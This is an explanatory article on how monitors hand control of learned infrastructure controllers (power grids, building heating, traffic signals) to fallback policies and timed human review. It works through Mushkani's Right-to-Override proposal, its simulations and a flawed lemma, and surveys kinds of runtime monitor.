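# Monitor-triggered escalation from automated infrastructure controllers to fallback policies and human review

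## Automated controllers and the escalation loop around them

Monitor-triggered escalation is a method for taking control of infrastructure away from an automated program when something goes wrong, and for deciding afterwards whether to give it back. These programs, called controllers, run power grids, heating and ventilation in buildings, traffic signals, cloud services and vehicle fleets. A controller repeatedly observes its system and chooses the next action, often many times a minute and with no person in between. Other software measures how well the system is working. When a measurement passes a limit, a simpler set of rules takes over, staff receive a notice, the event is logged, and a person must review it by a deadline.

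### What a controller does

On a power grid, supply has to match demand at every moment. If generators produce too much, the frequency of the alternating current rises above its normal value (60 cycles per second, or hertz, in North America), and if they produce too little it falls. Most generators therefore carry a governor, a device that senses the frequency and adjusts the generator's output to counteract any change. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training text from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares it to the cruise control of a car. Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz. A slower program, automatic generation control, does that. Every few seconds it computes how far one region is out of balance, a number with the name area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections,

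ACE = (actual flow − scheduled flow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Power flowing out of the region counts as positive, and B is a negative number representing the region's share of frequency support. In NERC's example, a region with B = −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz has bought 300 megawatts from its neighbours but is drawing 310, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The sum is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −10 + 5 = −5, so the region should be generating 5 megawatts more.

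A building's controller can be a simple timetable. In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) simulates a community centre whose scheduler turns the heating down at 20:00 to save energy, although older visitors stay until 22:00. In a cloud service, a typical controller is the autoscaler, which measures the load on the rented servers and starts more when the average passes, say, 70 per cent.

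All of these controllers are rule-based, so an engineer can read the formula, timetable or percentage that someone wrote down. The rule can still be wrong, but the engineer can check it. For example, an engineer reading the community centre's timetable can see within a minute that it has no input for who is in the room.

A controller is learned if its behaviour comes from training on data. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys one family of learned controllers, which began with a competition that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. The controller trains on a simulated grid that advances in five-minute steps. At each step it receives the state of the grid, s, and takes an action, a, such as disconnecting a line or rearranging the connections inside a substation. The simulator returns the next state and a reward,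 r. Over many simulated days, a training algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network to increase the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of all rewards, where the factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result is a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Switching lines costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive, and a trained controller may find cheap remedies that human operators overlook. However, its behaviour is encoded in the network's weights, not in readable rules such as "if this cable overheats, open that breaker".

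### Why testing beforehand is not enough

A grid with 20 lines, each in or out of service, has 2²⁰ configurations, more than a million, and demand at every node also varies continuously. Tests can only sample this space, whether the controller is rule-based or a neural network. A reader can reason about what a rule-based controller's formula will do between the tested points, but mostly cannot do this for a neural network.

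Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification has severe scaling problems when engineers apply it directly to large neural models. It also has a specification problem, because someone must state precisely what "safe" means before anyone can prove it. Even a successful proof about the model is useful only to the extent that it connects to the requirements of the whole system, including sensors and machinery. They consider good benchmark scores even weaker evidence, because these do not establish how the integrated system will behave in conditions unlike those of the training data.

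Those conditions also change after testing. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, warn of drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a model receives data that its training did not represent. A new factory or a few thousand rooftop solar panels would change the grid enough to cause drift, and a certificate issued beforehand would not cover the changed grid.

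So engineers prove a simple controller safe instead of the complicated one, keep it ready, and focus on deciding when to hand over to it. The Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues build on, is the classic example.

### Why operators cannot simply switch it off

Unlike many machines, infrastructure is not made safe by switching it off, because people depend on it and stopping one part can endanger the rest. For example, van der Sar and colleagues explain that when an operator disconnects a power line, its electricity shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them.

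The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows how automatic protective disconnections can cascade across a power grid. An expert panel, whose findings were published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of many factors. The central one was a rise in voltage. Generators disconnected automatically to protect equipment when the voltage at their terminals went too high. But those generators had also been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical energy that swings back and forth without doing work. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage higher and set off the next. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours, and trains, traffic signals and telecommunications also failed. The panel does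 not list a learned controller among the causes. The cascade came from many automatic disconnections, most of them sensible for the machines they protected.

Whatever replaces a failing controller must therefore keep the service going, perhaps less efficiently.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose the community centre replaces its timetable with a learned controller that predicts when people will come and heats the building accordingly. The temperatures below are illustrative.

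The first part of the loop is a monitor, a quantity that software computes while the controller runs to judge whether the controller should stay in charge. Here it is the temperature of the coldest occupied room. The monitor has a threshold, the value at which the system must react, say 18 °C. A breach occurs when the temperature crosses this threshold. If a sensor beside a draughty window reports 17 °C while the room is warm, the breach is a false alarm. A missed detection is a real danger that causes no breach in time, such as a room without a sensor going cold.

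After a breach, an escalation map converts the monitors' readings into a severity level. One cold room might be level 1, and a whole cold building level 2. Each level has rules, set in advance, for which fallback applies, who is in charge, who is notified and how long they have to respond.

The fallback policy, a simpler control rule that engineers have checked beforehand, then takes over. In this building it is an ordinary thermostat that holds every room at 21 °C until closing time. It wastes energy in empty rooms, but people can trust it without understanding a neural network. Meanwhile, the software logs the readings, the time and the learned controller's proposed action, and notifies the duty engineer.

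The notice starts a timed review, in which a person must finish examining the breach by a deadline. It must be clear in advance what happens if the deadline is missed. Mushkani's proposed standard, the Right-to-Override, follows much the same sequence and allows four hours for the most urgent kind of pause. The community centre might decide that if four hours pass without a finding, the thermostat stays in control and the case goes to the engineer's manager.

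The last step is to return control to the learned controller. The engineer may first want the coldest room to stay above 19.5 °C for an hour. The gap between 18 and 19.5 °C is an example of hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for leaving a state than for entering it. Without the gap, heating control would switch back and forth between the two controllers all evening if a room hovered around 18 °C.

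### Override, alarm, interlock and emergency stop

The handover to the thermostat is an override, which is any replacement of the controller's action or authority by a machine or a person. The same heating system can illustrate older safety devices that look similar.

An alarm only informs people, for example by turning on a light in the caretaker's office. The learned controller carries on as before, so if the caretaker is out, nothing changes. An interlock blocks one particular action. For example, it can prevent a boiler from firing while its ventilation fan is stopped, regardless of the command it receives. The learned controller still controls everything else. An emergency stop, such as the red button on the boiler-room wall, removes power either immediately or after bringing the machine to a controlled halt. Machinery standards such as ISO 13850 set out its principles. An emergency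 stop leaves the building without heating, whereas after an override the building is heated from another source.

The distinction depends on whether one considers the plant or the grid. The relay that disconnected a Spanish solar plant was a kind of emergency stop for the plant and may have saved equipment, but the grid lost another generator and had no fallback for that loss.

### How much time a person has

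With human approval, the controller proposes an action and waits until a person agrees. With human review, the controller acts first and a person examines the action later. Approval is the stronger safeguard because it can prevent harm that a reviewer would only discover afterward, but it requires that actions can wait and are few enough for a person to check. Automatic generation control recalculates its error at least every six seconds, or at least 14,400 times a day, which is too often for an operator to approve each result. An operator could approve each proposal from a learned program that rearranges grid connections in five-minute steps, since it makes at most 288 proposals a day, most of which will be to change nothing.

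The durations vary greatly. In the table, the first four rows follow NERC, and the last three follow the limits that Mushkani proposes for city systems. The right-hand column shows what each duration means for a person.

| Time | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to 12 seconds | The spinning mass of generators slows a change in frequency; governors and relays begin to react | Nothing, except to have chosen good settings beforehand |
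| 10 to 60 seconds | Governors steady the frequency | Notice an alarm |
| 1 to 10 minutes | Automatic generation control restores the frequency | Adjust generation by hand |
| 10 minutes to hours | Operators bring in reserves and replace those already used | Compare options, approve single actions |
| Up to 4 hours | A duty engineer's pause of an algorithm | Investigate a breach |
| Up to 72 hours | A pause by the municipality | Examine effects on access, fairness and service |
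| Up to 30 days | A hold by a civic board | Notify the public, require a plan for repair |

On the day of the Iberian blackout, grid operators faced two of these time scales within half an hour. Between 12:03 and 12:22 the grid oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised voltages. Then, at 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the 400-kilovolt grid on the transformer's other side was at 417.9 kilovolts at that moment, still within the usual European limit of 420. Twenty-two seconds after the trip, Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe.

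Spain had unused shunt reactors that might have helped. These coils absorb reactive power and so lower voltage, but operators connected them by hand. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing, reports that about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Even skilled, attentive operators could not have made a considered decision and carried it out across a national grid in 22 seconds. The panel now recommends automatic switching. Automation alone would not have been sufficient, however, because the emergency plans that automatically disconnect customers worked as designed but were built for falling frequency rather than voltage problems.

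CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Their more detailed advice is to set thresholds at which a person steps in and to make sure that the system can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. This is easier to follow than requiring approval of every action, which would rule out learned controllers wherever seconds matter. For the fast entries in the table, then, people exercise control by choosing thresholds and fallbacks in advance and reviewing their effects afterwards.

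### Where learned controllers act and where they advise

In electricity, learned systems mostly advise. The joint guidance that NSA (2025) announced on 3 December, and that seven further agencies co-wrote, sorts present and possible uses by layer. In the lowest layer, close to the machinery, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. The last two uses are actions rather than advice. In the layers above, models alert operators, predict which parts will need maintenance and recommend what to do. Large language models are mainly in the office networks, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial systems.

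Industry reports are consistent with this. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* similarly says that the company's AI does not control the process directly. An article in Power Magazine by an Emerson author concedes that AI is struggling to take hold in the control layer. As a vendor, Emerson has reasons to reassure nervous customers, but no obvious reason to understate how widely the technology is used.

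AI is beginning to act on infrastructure as well as advise its operators. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and to isolate faults, which changes the grid. They expect that utilities may need hybrid designs with fallback and manual modes for high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection. The line-switching programs that van der Sar and colleagues survey could in principle act on their own, but the survey presents them as possible help for human operators. Vehicles have gone further, because an autonomous car cannot wait for an operator to approve braking. Zheng and colleagues describe large pre-trained models as increasingly common in such vehicles, and propose that these models help with perception and planning without controlling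 the vehicle directly.

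## The Right-to-Override, a full specification for power, buildings and traffic

The community centre and the longer time limits above come from the Right-to-Override, a standard that Mushkani proposed in September 2025. It covers electricity distribution, public buildings and traffic signals, and it specifies nearly every part of the loop. The European Union's AI Act already requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system safely, and North American grid standards already prescribe emergency configurations in advance. But in Mushkani's view, existing rules don't fully specify who outside the operating organisation may interrupt a controller, what evidence they need, or what counts as a safe state for each kind of system.

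### Algorithm 1, line by line

The core of the proposal is a procedure of nine lines, which the software runs at each time step. In plain words:

1. Take the controller P, the current state sₜ, the monitors, their thresholds, a fallback for each severity level, and an escalation map.
2. Compute the action aₜ = P(sₜ) that the controller would take, and the current value of every monitor.
3. Check whether any monitor violates its threshold.
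4. If one does, find the severity level with the escalation map.
5. Log the evidence, notify the people concerned, and apply the fallback for that level.
6. Start a timer and open a review for that level.
7. If no monitor violates its threshold, go to line 8 instead.
8. Carry out aₜ and continue monitoring.
9. End the check.

Suppose P chooses which districts to cut off during a power shortage. In line 2 it proposes a cut. If no monitor shows a breach, the switches receive that proposal in line 8. If even one does, they receive the fallback's instructions in line 5 instead, however good the other readings are. The algorithm can't prevent the first unfair cut, because most of the monitors measure harm that has already happened, but it does prevent the next one.

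Mushkani presumably means the fallback to stay in charge until the review ends, but no line of the procedure provides for this. At the time step after the fallback starts, the software begins again from the top. If the fallback has brought the monitors back within bounds, line 8 returns control to P, even if the review has barely begun. In the traffic simulation described below, the threshold is a median wait of 60 seconds. The ordinary controller produces about 90 seconds and the fallback about 56, so a literal implementation of the nine lines would switch back and forth between the two. The proposal also has no rule for whether P returns, the fallback stays, or the case moves up a level when a timer runs out.

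### The four monitors

Mushkani defines four monitors and gives default thresholds for three of them.

| Monitor | What it measures | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity ratio, D | Harm to a designated group relative to harm to everyone else | 1.2 or more |
| Predicted hazard rate, R | Dangerous events expected per hour | 0.0001 or more |
| Accessibility downtime, A | Minutes in 24 hours during which a group lacks access, for example because a lift is broken | 30 or more |
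| Service quality, Q | An index tied to the service agreement, for example on how regularly buses run | At or below a minimum that depends on the service |

A hazard rate of 0.0001 per hour means one dangerous event in 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months. Nobody could observe such a rate quickly enough to react to it, so the figure has to come from a predictive model, which the proposal leaves open. The disparity ratio, by contrast, has an explicit formula:

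Dₜ = [mean hₜ(g) / mean bₜ(g)] ÷ [mean hₜ(ḡ) / mean bₜ(ḡ)]

Here g is the designated group, such as customers with medical needs, and ḡ is everyone else. In a power shortage, the harm h is the electricity that customers wanted but did not get, and the baseline b is the electricity they wanted. If the designated group wanted 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and lost 9, while everyone else wanted 300 and lost 18, the loss rates are 9 and 6 per cent, so D is 1.5, which is a breach.

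The ratio ignores the size of the harm, since losses of 0.03 and 0.02 per cent also give 1.5. It is undefined when everyone else loses nothing, although that is the worst case for the protected group. It also triggers a response in only one direction. If everyone else loses power at five times the protected group's rate, D is 0.2 and nothing happens. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) instead compares power cuts across the places on a grid using a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known for its use with incomes. The coefficient rises with inequality no matter which places lose most, but by itself it gives a clinic no priority over a car park.

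The thresholds are illustrative. Mushkani wants each city to set its own through public deliberation, and the organisations that advised on the project endorsed none of the numbers.

### Who may override, and for how long

Each of the three severity levels has its own time limit and grounds. At Level 1, the duty engineer may order a pause of up to four hours for an immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity. At Level 2, a designated city official may order a pause of up to 72 hours when monitors of fairness, accessibility or service quality have crossed their thresholds. At Level 3, a standing civic board with community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days for harm that is material, persistent or systemic.

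Any resident may request an override, but only the official or the board can grant one at the two higher levels. They must cite a monitor that has crossed its threshold. A duty engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. At every level, people may apply only a fallback that engineers have validated beforehand:

- For power, the fallback rotates the cuts among districts with a cap on disparity, and exempts clinics and lifts. It also takes machine learning out of dispatch and returns to a fixed procedure that keeps the grid stable if any one component fails.
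- In buildings, it keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24 °C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million.
- At junctions, it runs a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle, whether or not anyone has pressed the button, and gives buses priority on certain routes.

These rules conflict with Algorithm 1. The policy requires a person to decide first at levels 2 and 3, but the algorithm applies the fallback for any level as soon as a monitor crosses its threshold. A city could reconcile the two by letting the software apply the fallback at once and asking the official to confirm it afterwards, but Mushkani does not choose between the readings. The sample configuration file is also incomplete. It assigns level 2 a fallback named "municipal_safe" and separately lists the actual fallbacks for power, buildings and transport, but it does not connect the two, so a programmer would have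 to decide what "municipal_safe" means for a traffic light.

### The Deliberative Audit Method

The Deliberative Audit Method is a sequence of meetings, trials and documents that prepares people to use these powers. Before launch, participants agree on roles, the services that need protection, and the fallbacks. The operator documents the model and its data. Operators and community organisations then use historical logs and maps to work through scenarios and find out which districts or groups a decision would affect.

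The new controller then runs in shadow mode, computing its actions without controlling any equipment. Staff can check that the monitors, dashboards and notices work, but they learn less about whether the new controller would cause a breach, because the waits and power cuts that the monitors measure still result from the old one. Later, in a tabletop exercise, operators and community organisations talk through an imagined incident and agree on what counts as evidence. Finally, the city decides whether to launch and publishes its reasons, the thresholds and the fallbacks.

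In a "blameless" review after an incident, reviewers look for causes in the technology, the organisation and the flow of data. They record on a worksheet which monitor crossed its threshold, the level and duration of the override, the groups affected, and the repairs still to be made. The pre-launch worksheet has room for dissent as well as agreement. A city can therefore launch over the objection of a tenants' association, for example, but the objection stays on file.

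Mushkani developed the monitors and fallbacks with a steering group of municipal practitioners and leaders of organisations for older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing. They held walkthroughs and tabletop drills with synthetic maps and data. This shows that such meetings are possible, but Mushkani made no comparison with a city that prepared differently, and the simulations test only the control rules.

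### Load shedding

Load shedding means disconnecting some customers on purpose so that demand does not exceed supply. The simulation covers one day, including a shortage, in 15-minute steps, and divides customers into a protected group and a general group. The ordinary controller minimises a weighted cost of the cuts, with weights that disadvantage the protected group. The override begins when the disparity ratio exceeds its cap or protected districts approach their minimum service.

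| | Ordinary controller | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity cut (MWh) | 76.51 | 76.51 |
| Cut from protected customers (MWh) | 49.72 | 14.22 |
| Cut from general customers (MWh) | 26.78 | 62.29 |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

These figures imply that the protected customers account for about a quarter of the demand. They bore 65 per cent of the cuts under the ordinary controller and 19 per cent with the override.

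A ratio of 0.69 means that the imbalance has reversed. The general group now loses power at 1.45 times the protected group's rate (1/0.69), which would breach the cap of 1.2 if the ratio were measured in that direction. Equal loss rates would have taken about 19 MWh from the protected customers, and a cap of 1.2 in both directions would have allowed between 16.5 and 21.7 MWh. The fallback took 14.22 MWh. This may be deliberate, because the fallback holds certain districts back from the cuts and a ventilator needs power more than a television does. If so, the fallback is prioritizing need, and the cap did not determine the outcome. A city that wants this priority should state its size, since general customers lose more than twice as much electricity as before.

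Mushkani's simulation assumes an unchanged total to isolate the effect on fairness. In practice, fairness can reduce the total an operator can collect. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) proves this for virtual power plants, which pool the flexible demand of many customers. A fairness rule shifts the burden to customers who are more expensive to call on, and the total falls if they have too little to give. On a grid already short of power, the operator would have to find the missing energy elsewhere. *Sharing the Load* (2022), which plans power shutoffs to prevent wildfires, explicitly allows a similar trade-off. Its fairer plans may raise the risk of fire, but only by a small percentage that the planner fixes in advance.

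Another option is to build fairness into the controller. Optimising for both cost and fairness is usually too slow for an emergency, but *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained program that solves the problem within milliseconds, tested on a three-node toy grid and a realistic test system. Such a controller would cause fewer breaches, but an override would still be useful for harms that the designers had not included in the objective.

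### Heating

The second simulation models the community centre on a cold day, when the timetable turns the heating down two hours before the older visitors leave. With the override, staff can tell the system that people are still there, and the fallback keeps the rooms at a comfortable temperature. This eliminates the two hours of discomfort and raises the building's energy use from 6,920.5 to 6,997.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), an increase of 77 kWh or 1.1 per cent.

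The improvement follows almost directly from the set-up, since the heating stays on for the two cold hours. The useful result is the cost of that extra heating. This is the only one of the three simulations in which a person starts the override. Staff supply a fact missing from the timetable and don't have to wait for a reading to cross a threshold.

Many people already have a small override of this kind at home. In Quebec, electricity programmes automatically adjust household thermostats at peak hours, and residents can change them back. Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues simulated this behaviour with a learned controller for ten buildings in *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response* (2024). According to a summary by IBPSA-USA, a building simulation association, the data came from 701 households, and planners who assume everyone stays comfortable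 could overestimate how much demand they can shift. A single override does little harm, as in the community centre, but a utility that relies on thousands of homes has to expect many at once.

### Traffic signals

The third simulation has 16 junctions in a square grid, with pedestrians, cars and one bus route. The ordinary controller adapts the signals to keep vehicles moving. The override begins when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites passes 60 seconds or when bus service becomes too irregular.

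| | Ordinary controller | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian wait, median (s) | 90.4 | 55.9 |
| Pedestrian wait, mean (s) | 102.8 | 54.6 |
| Vehicle delay, median (s) | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Vehicle delay, mean (s) | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| Deviation from planned interval between buses, mean (min) | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| The same, 95th percentile (min) | 3.61 | 1.66 |

On average, the fallback saves each pedestrian 48.2 seconds and delays each vehicle by 6.0 seconds. Total waiting time therefore falls if there is more than one pedestrian for every eight vehicles, ignoring buses and car passengers. That ratio is likely near a school or a home for older people but unlikely on a road through an industrial estate, so the fallback could be worthwhile in some places but not others.

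The specification limits a pedestrian's red light to 60 seconds. People who arrive at random during a 60-second red light wait 30 seconds on average, but the simulated mean wait is 54.6 seconds. The simulation may add up the waits at several crossings, or it may use longer red lights than the specification allows. Mushkani does not explain the difference, and a city would need to know the reason before copying the fallback.

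### Lemma 1 and a counterexample

The proposal includes one mathematical guarantee, Lemma 1, about the fallbacks at levels 2 and 3. If the protected group's loss rate is at most τ times the general group's in every time step, then the disparity ratio for the whole period under the fallback is also at most τ. The cap τ is 1.2 by default.

This is false. Suppose both groups use 100 MWh in a day, but the protected group uses more of it in the evening, when there is a shortage.

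| | Protected: demand | Protected: cut | General: demand | General: cut | Ratio of loss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 MWh | 0 | 60 MWh | 0 | No cuts |
| Evening | 60 MWh | 7.2 MWh (12%) | 40 MWh | 4 MWh (10%) | 1.2 |
| Whole period | 100 MWh | 7.2 MWh (7.2%) | 100 MWh | 4 MWh (4%) | 1.8 |

Each step respects the cap, and yet over the whole period the protected group loses power at 1.8 times the general group's rate.

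Let rₜ be the protected group's loss rate in step t and qₜ the general group's. Mushkani assumes rₜ ≤ τqₜ and mistakenly sums both sides over all the steps without weighting them, which gives Σrₜ ≤ τΣqₜ. A group's loss rate for the whole period is its total loss divided by its total demand. This equals Σwₜrₜ for the protected group and Σvₜqₜ for the general group, where wₜ and vₜ are the shares of each group's own demand that fall in step t. In the example, the evening has a weight of 0.6 for the protected group but only 0.4 for the general group, so an evening power cut counts for more in the protected group's total.

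If the demand of the two groups stays in constant proportion, the weights are equal and the lemma holds. Otherwise, the ratio for the whole period is only guaranteed to be at most τ times the largest value of wₜ/vₜ. Here that bound is 1.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.8, which equals the ratio in the table. Real groups are unlikely to keep a constant proportion, since people who are ill or retired are at home at different hours from commuters.

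Applying the cap to running totals would fix this. To cut the same 11.2 MWh in the evening, the fallback would then take about 6.1 MWh from the protected group and 5.1 MWh from the general group, a ratio of 1.2 for the whole period. Related work already uses running totals. *Sharing the Load* adjusts its fairness rule each day for the power that customers have already lost. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) divides all the energy a customer has received by all the energy the customer has requested, and favours customers with lower ratios.

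### Errors, delays and human decisions

All three simulations use synthetic data, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any city. Each table reports a single deterministic scenario. The methods section mentions tests with other values for the disparity cap and the accessibility threshold, but the paper does not report their results. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether a cap of 1.5 would have produced a similar outcome with fewer overrides.

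The monitors in the simulations receive the true values. A real utility would have to estimate how much electricity disconnected customers would have used and know which of them have medical needs. Errors in either would cause false alarms and missed detections, and the simulations don't show how often these would occur.

They also leave out the time people need to act. The policy requires a city official to approve a level 2 pause. Suppose the official approves it after a quarter of the day's cuts have already taken place. If the cuts before and after follow the proportions in the load-shedding table, the protected group loses about 23 MWh instead of 14, and the day's disparity ratio is 1.31, which is above the cap even though the fallback works perfectly. To keep the day within the cap, the official would have to approve the pause before about a fifth of the cuts had taken place. In a five-hour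 shortage with cuts spread evenly over time, that leaves about one hour to notice the problem, examine the evidence and act.

It is also unclear how much the override contributes. The tables compare an ordinary controller with a fairer one, and Mushkani does not report how often a monitor crossed its threshold or how long the fallback ran. If walk signals in every cycle delay drivers by only six seconds, a city could adopt them as its normal timetable. An override is worth its complexity when the fallback has drawbacks too great to run it all the time, or when the harm is rare and hard to foresee. The heating example comes closest to meeting these conditions, since staff act on information that the timetable does not include.

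### Should residents and civic boards have this power?

The first argument for giving outsiders a role is that they bear the harm. An engineer who watches average vehicle delay may never learn that people outside a clinic wait a minute and a half to cross. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had already argued that because AI systems have become part of society's infrastructure, the people whose lives they shape should help govern them. An operator also has its own reasons to keep a controller running, such as the money already spent on it.

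Without a formal power to override an automated system, people have to use complaints, protests and courts. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system. One of the slowest concerned a formula that Idaho used to set home care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, and the plaintiffs argued that they had no fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had still not fully introduced it. Four other cases ended within a year, including the one over Britain's grading algorithm in 2020. In all four, the harm was clear, the responsible institution was easy to identify, and a cheap alternative was available.

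This indirectly supports two parts of the Right-to-Override, the prepared fallback and the authority to impose it. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented public disputes, mostly about matters like benefits, policing and chatbots. A slow court case about a budget formula is weak evidence of how a civic board would handle a power grid.

The main worry is strategic use, which Mushkani mentions in a single clause as something real deployments will have to design against. It deserves more attention because, in the load-shedding table, the override moves about 35.5 MWh of power cuts from one group to the other. Customers therefore have a reason to seek protected status, and a well-organised neighbourhood has a reason to press for a hold that sends cuts or traffic elsewhere. The rules contain some defences. Residents can only make requests, the official or board must cite a breach, and nobody can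 invent a new fallback to suit one district. The duty engineer's pause is less protected against misuse, because it can precede the evidence and no rule prevents a second four-hour pause straight after the first.

Operators can be strategic too, and might argue for loose thresholds or for a group so broad that the average hides the harm. If 50 households in a group of 1,000 lose all their power, the group's average loss is only 5 per cent. Pi and colleagues found that institutions often denied or played down harm, withheld information, or made small concessions to gain time. A civic board that depends on the operator for its figures would be vulnerable to all of these tactics.

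Mushkani's later work gives the public body less power. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes "deliberative cells", standing groups that can recommend a pause or a return to an earlier version, while a council committee authorises high-impact uses. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis, suggests cells of 12 to 18 members that meet every three months, with extra sessions when needed. It warns that organised interests may capture a cell, that members may tire, and that a city may complete all the paperwork without changing any decision. Its remedies include term limits, conflict-of-interest rules, payment for members and a route of appeal.

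Both works concern software that scores streets or generates images for planners, where a decision can usually wait for a meeting. Neither tests the Right-to-Override on a controller, and the thesis does not cite the earlier proposal. There appears to be no published reply from other researchers and no trial in a city.

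## What a monitor measures

Most of the Right-to-Override's monitors measure harm that people have already suffered. Engineers need measurements that change earlier to take over from a controller before it does damage, and several kinds are available.

Written as a formula, a monitor's value at time t depends on the readings so far and, in some designs, on the action that the controller is about to take:

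mₜ = M(y₀, …, yₜ, aₜ)

Here y is the set of sensor readings and a is the action. The formula omits the system's true state because software only has readings of it. The computation must also finish in time to stop or correct the action, so a perfect simulation that takes an hour is useless for a decision due in a minute.

Each row of the table describes a different monitor for the same hypothetical tank, which stores a town's drinking water. A learned controller runs the pumps that fill the tank, and the pump house floods if the water rises above 10.0 m.

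| Kind of monitor | On the tank | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical margin | 10.0 m minus the measured depth | Closeness to a hard limit, whatever the cause | Whether there is still time to act |
| Distance to the edge of the recoverable region | The greatest depth at which closing a valve still prevents a flood, minus the measured depth | The last moment at which the fallback works | Errors in the assumptions about the water and the valve |
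| Disagreement between prediction and outcome | The depth predicted a minute ago minus the depth measured now | Leaks, stuck valves, outdated models | Dangers that the model predicts correctly |
| Unfamiliarity of the input | How far today's inflow lies from the inflows in the training data | Conditions that the training did not cover | Mistakes in ordinary conditions |
| Harm to the people served | Number of homes without water | Effects that no engineering limit represents | Harm that has not happened yet |

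### Margins, surprises and unfamiliar inputs

A power grid has a physical margin like the tank's. A line's loading, ρ, is the current it carries divided by the most it can carry without overheating. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) defines the margin as 1 − max ρ, so a grid whose most heavily loaded line is at 85 per cent has a margin of 0.15. Malik's software simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line's loading would exceed 98 per cent, in which case the controller does nothing for that step.

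In 20 simulated episodes with a forced line outage, a learned controller lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps without the veto and 158 with it. Even with the veto, the busiest line peaked at 114 per cent on average, probably because doing nothing cannot relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. The margin was accurate, but it does not measure whether the available remedy will work. The benefit also depended on the grid, since the controller without the veto survived every episode on a larger one.

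Disagreement monitors can give a warning while the margin is still large. Suppose the controller's model predicts that the water will rise 2 cm in the next minute, and it rises 5 cm. The extra 3 cm matters little in a half-empty tank, but it suggests that an outlet is blocked or that the model is out of date. The warning is also useful for the fallback. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so a safety design made for the intact system may no longer work. However, a controller that correctly predicts a flood and keeps pumping produces no disagreement.

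A simple unfamiliarity monitor measures how many standard deviations an input is from its average in the training data. If inflow in that data averaged 400 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation of 50, an inflow of 600 is four standard deviations away, and nobody has evidence of how the controller will respond. The monitor can give a warning before the controller has made any mistake. But unusual inputs are often harmless, and a neural network can also make mistakes on inputs that look ordinary. More elaborate monitors use the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such estimates can flag unreliable outputs, but notes that they provide no guarantees.

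### Harm to the people served

None of these numbers measures whether the system is doing its job. If the controller keeps the tank nearly empty all week, the water never comes near 10.0 m, but the taps at the top of the town run dry.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied a similar gap using simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and arrive before running out of fuel. They injected faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, that could make the trip fail without making the driving dangerous. They ran each method 108 times.

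| Monitor | Faults detected | Interventions per run | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 44% |
| Driving safety only | 0% | 1.4 | 44% |
| Present state of the trip | 41% | 30.3 | 44% |
| Driving safety and the trip, predicted several steps ahead | 59% | 5.4 | 73% |

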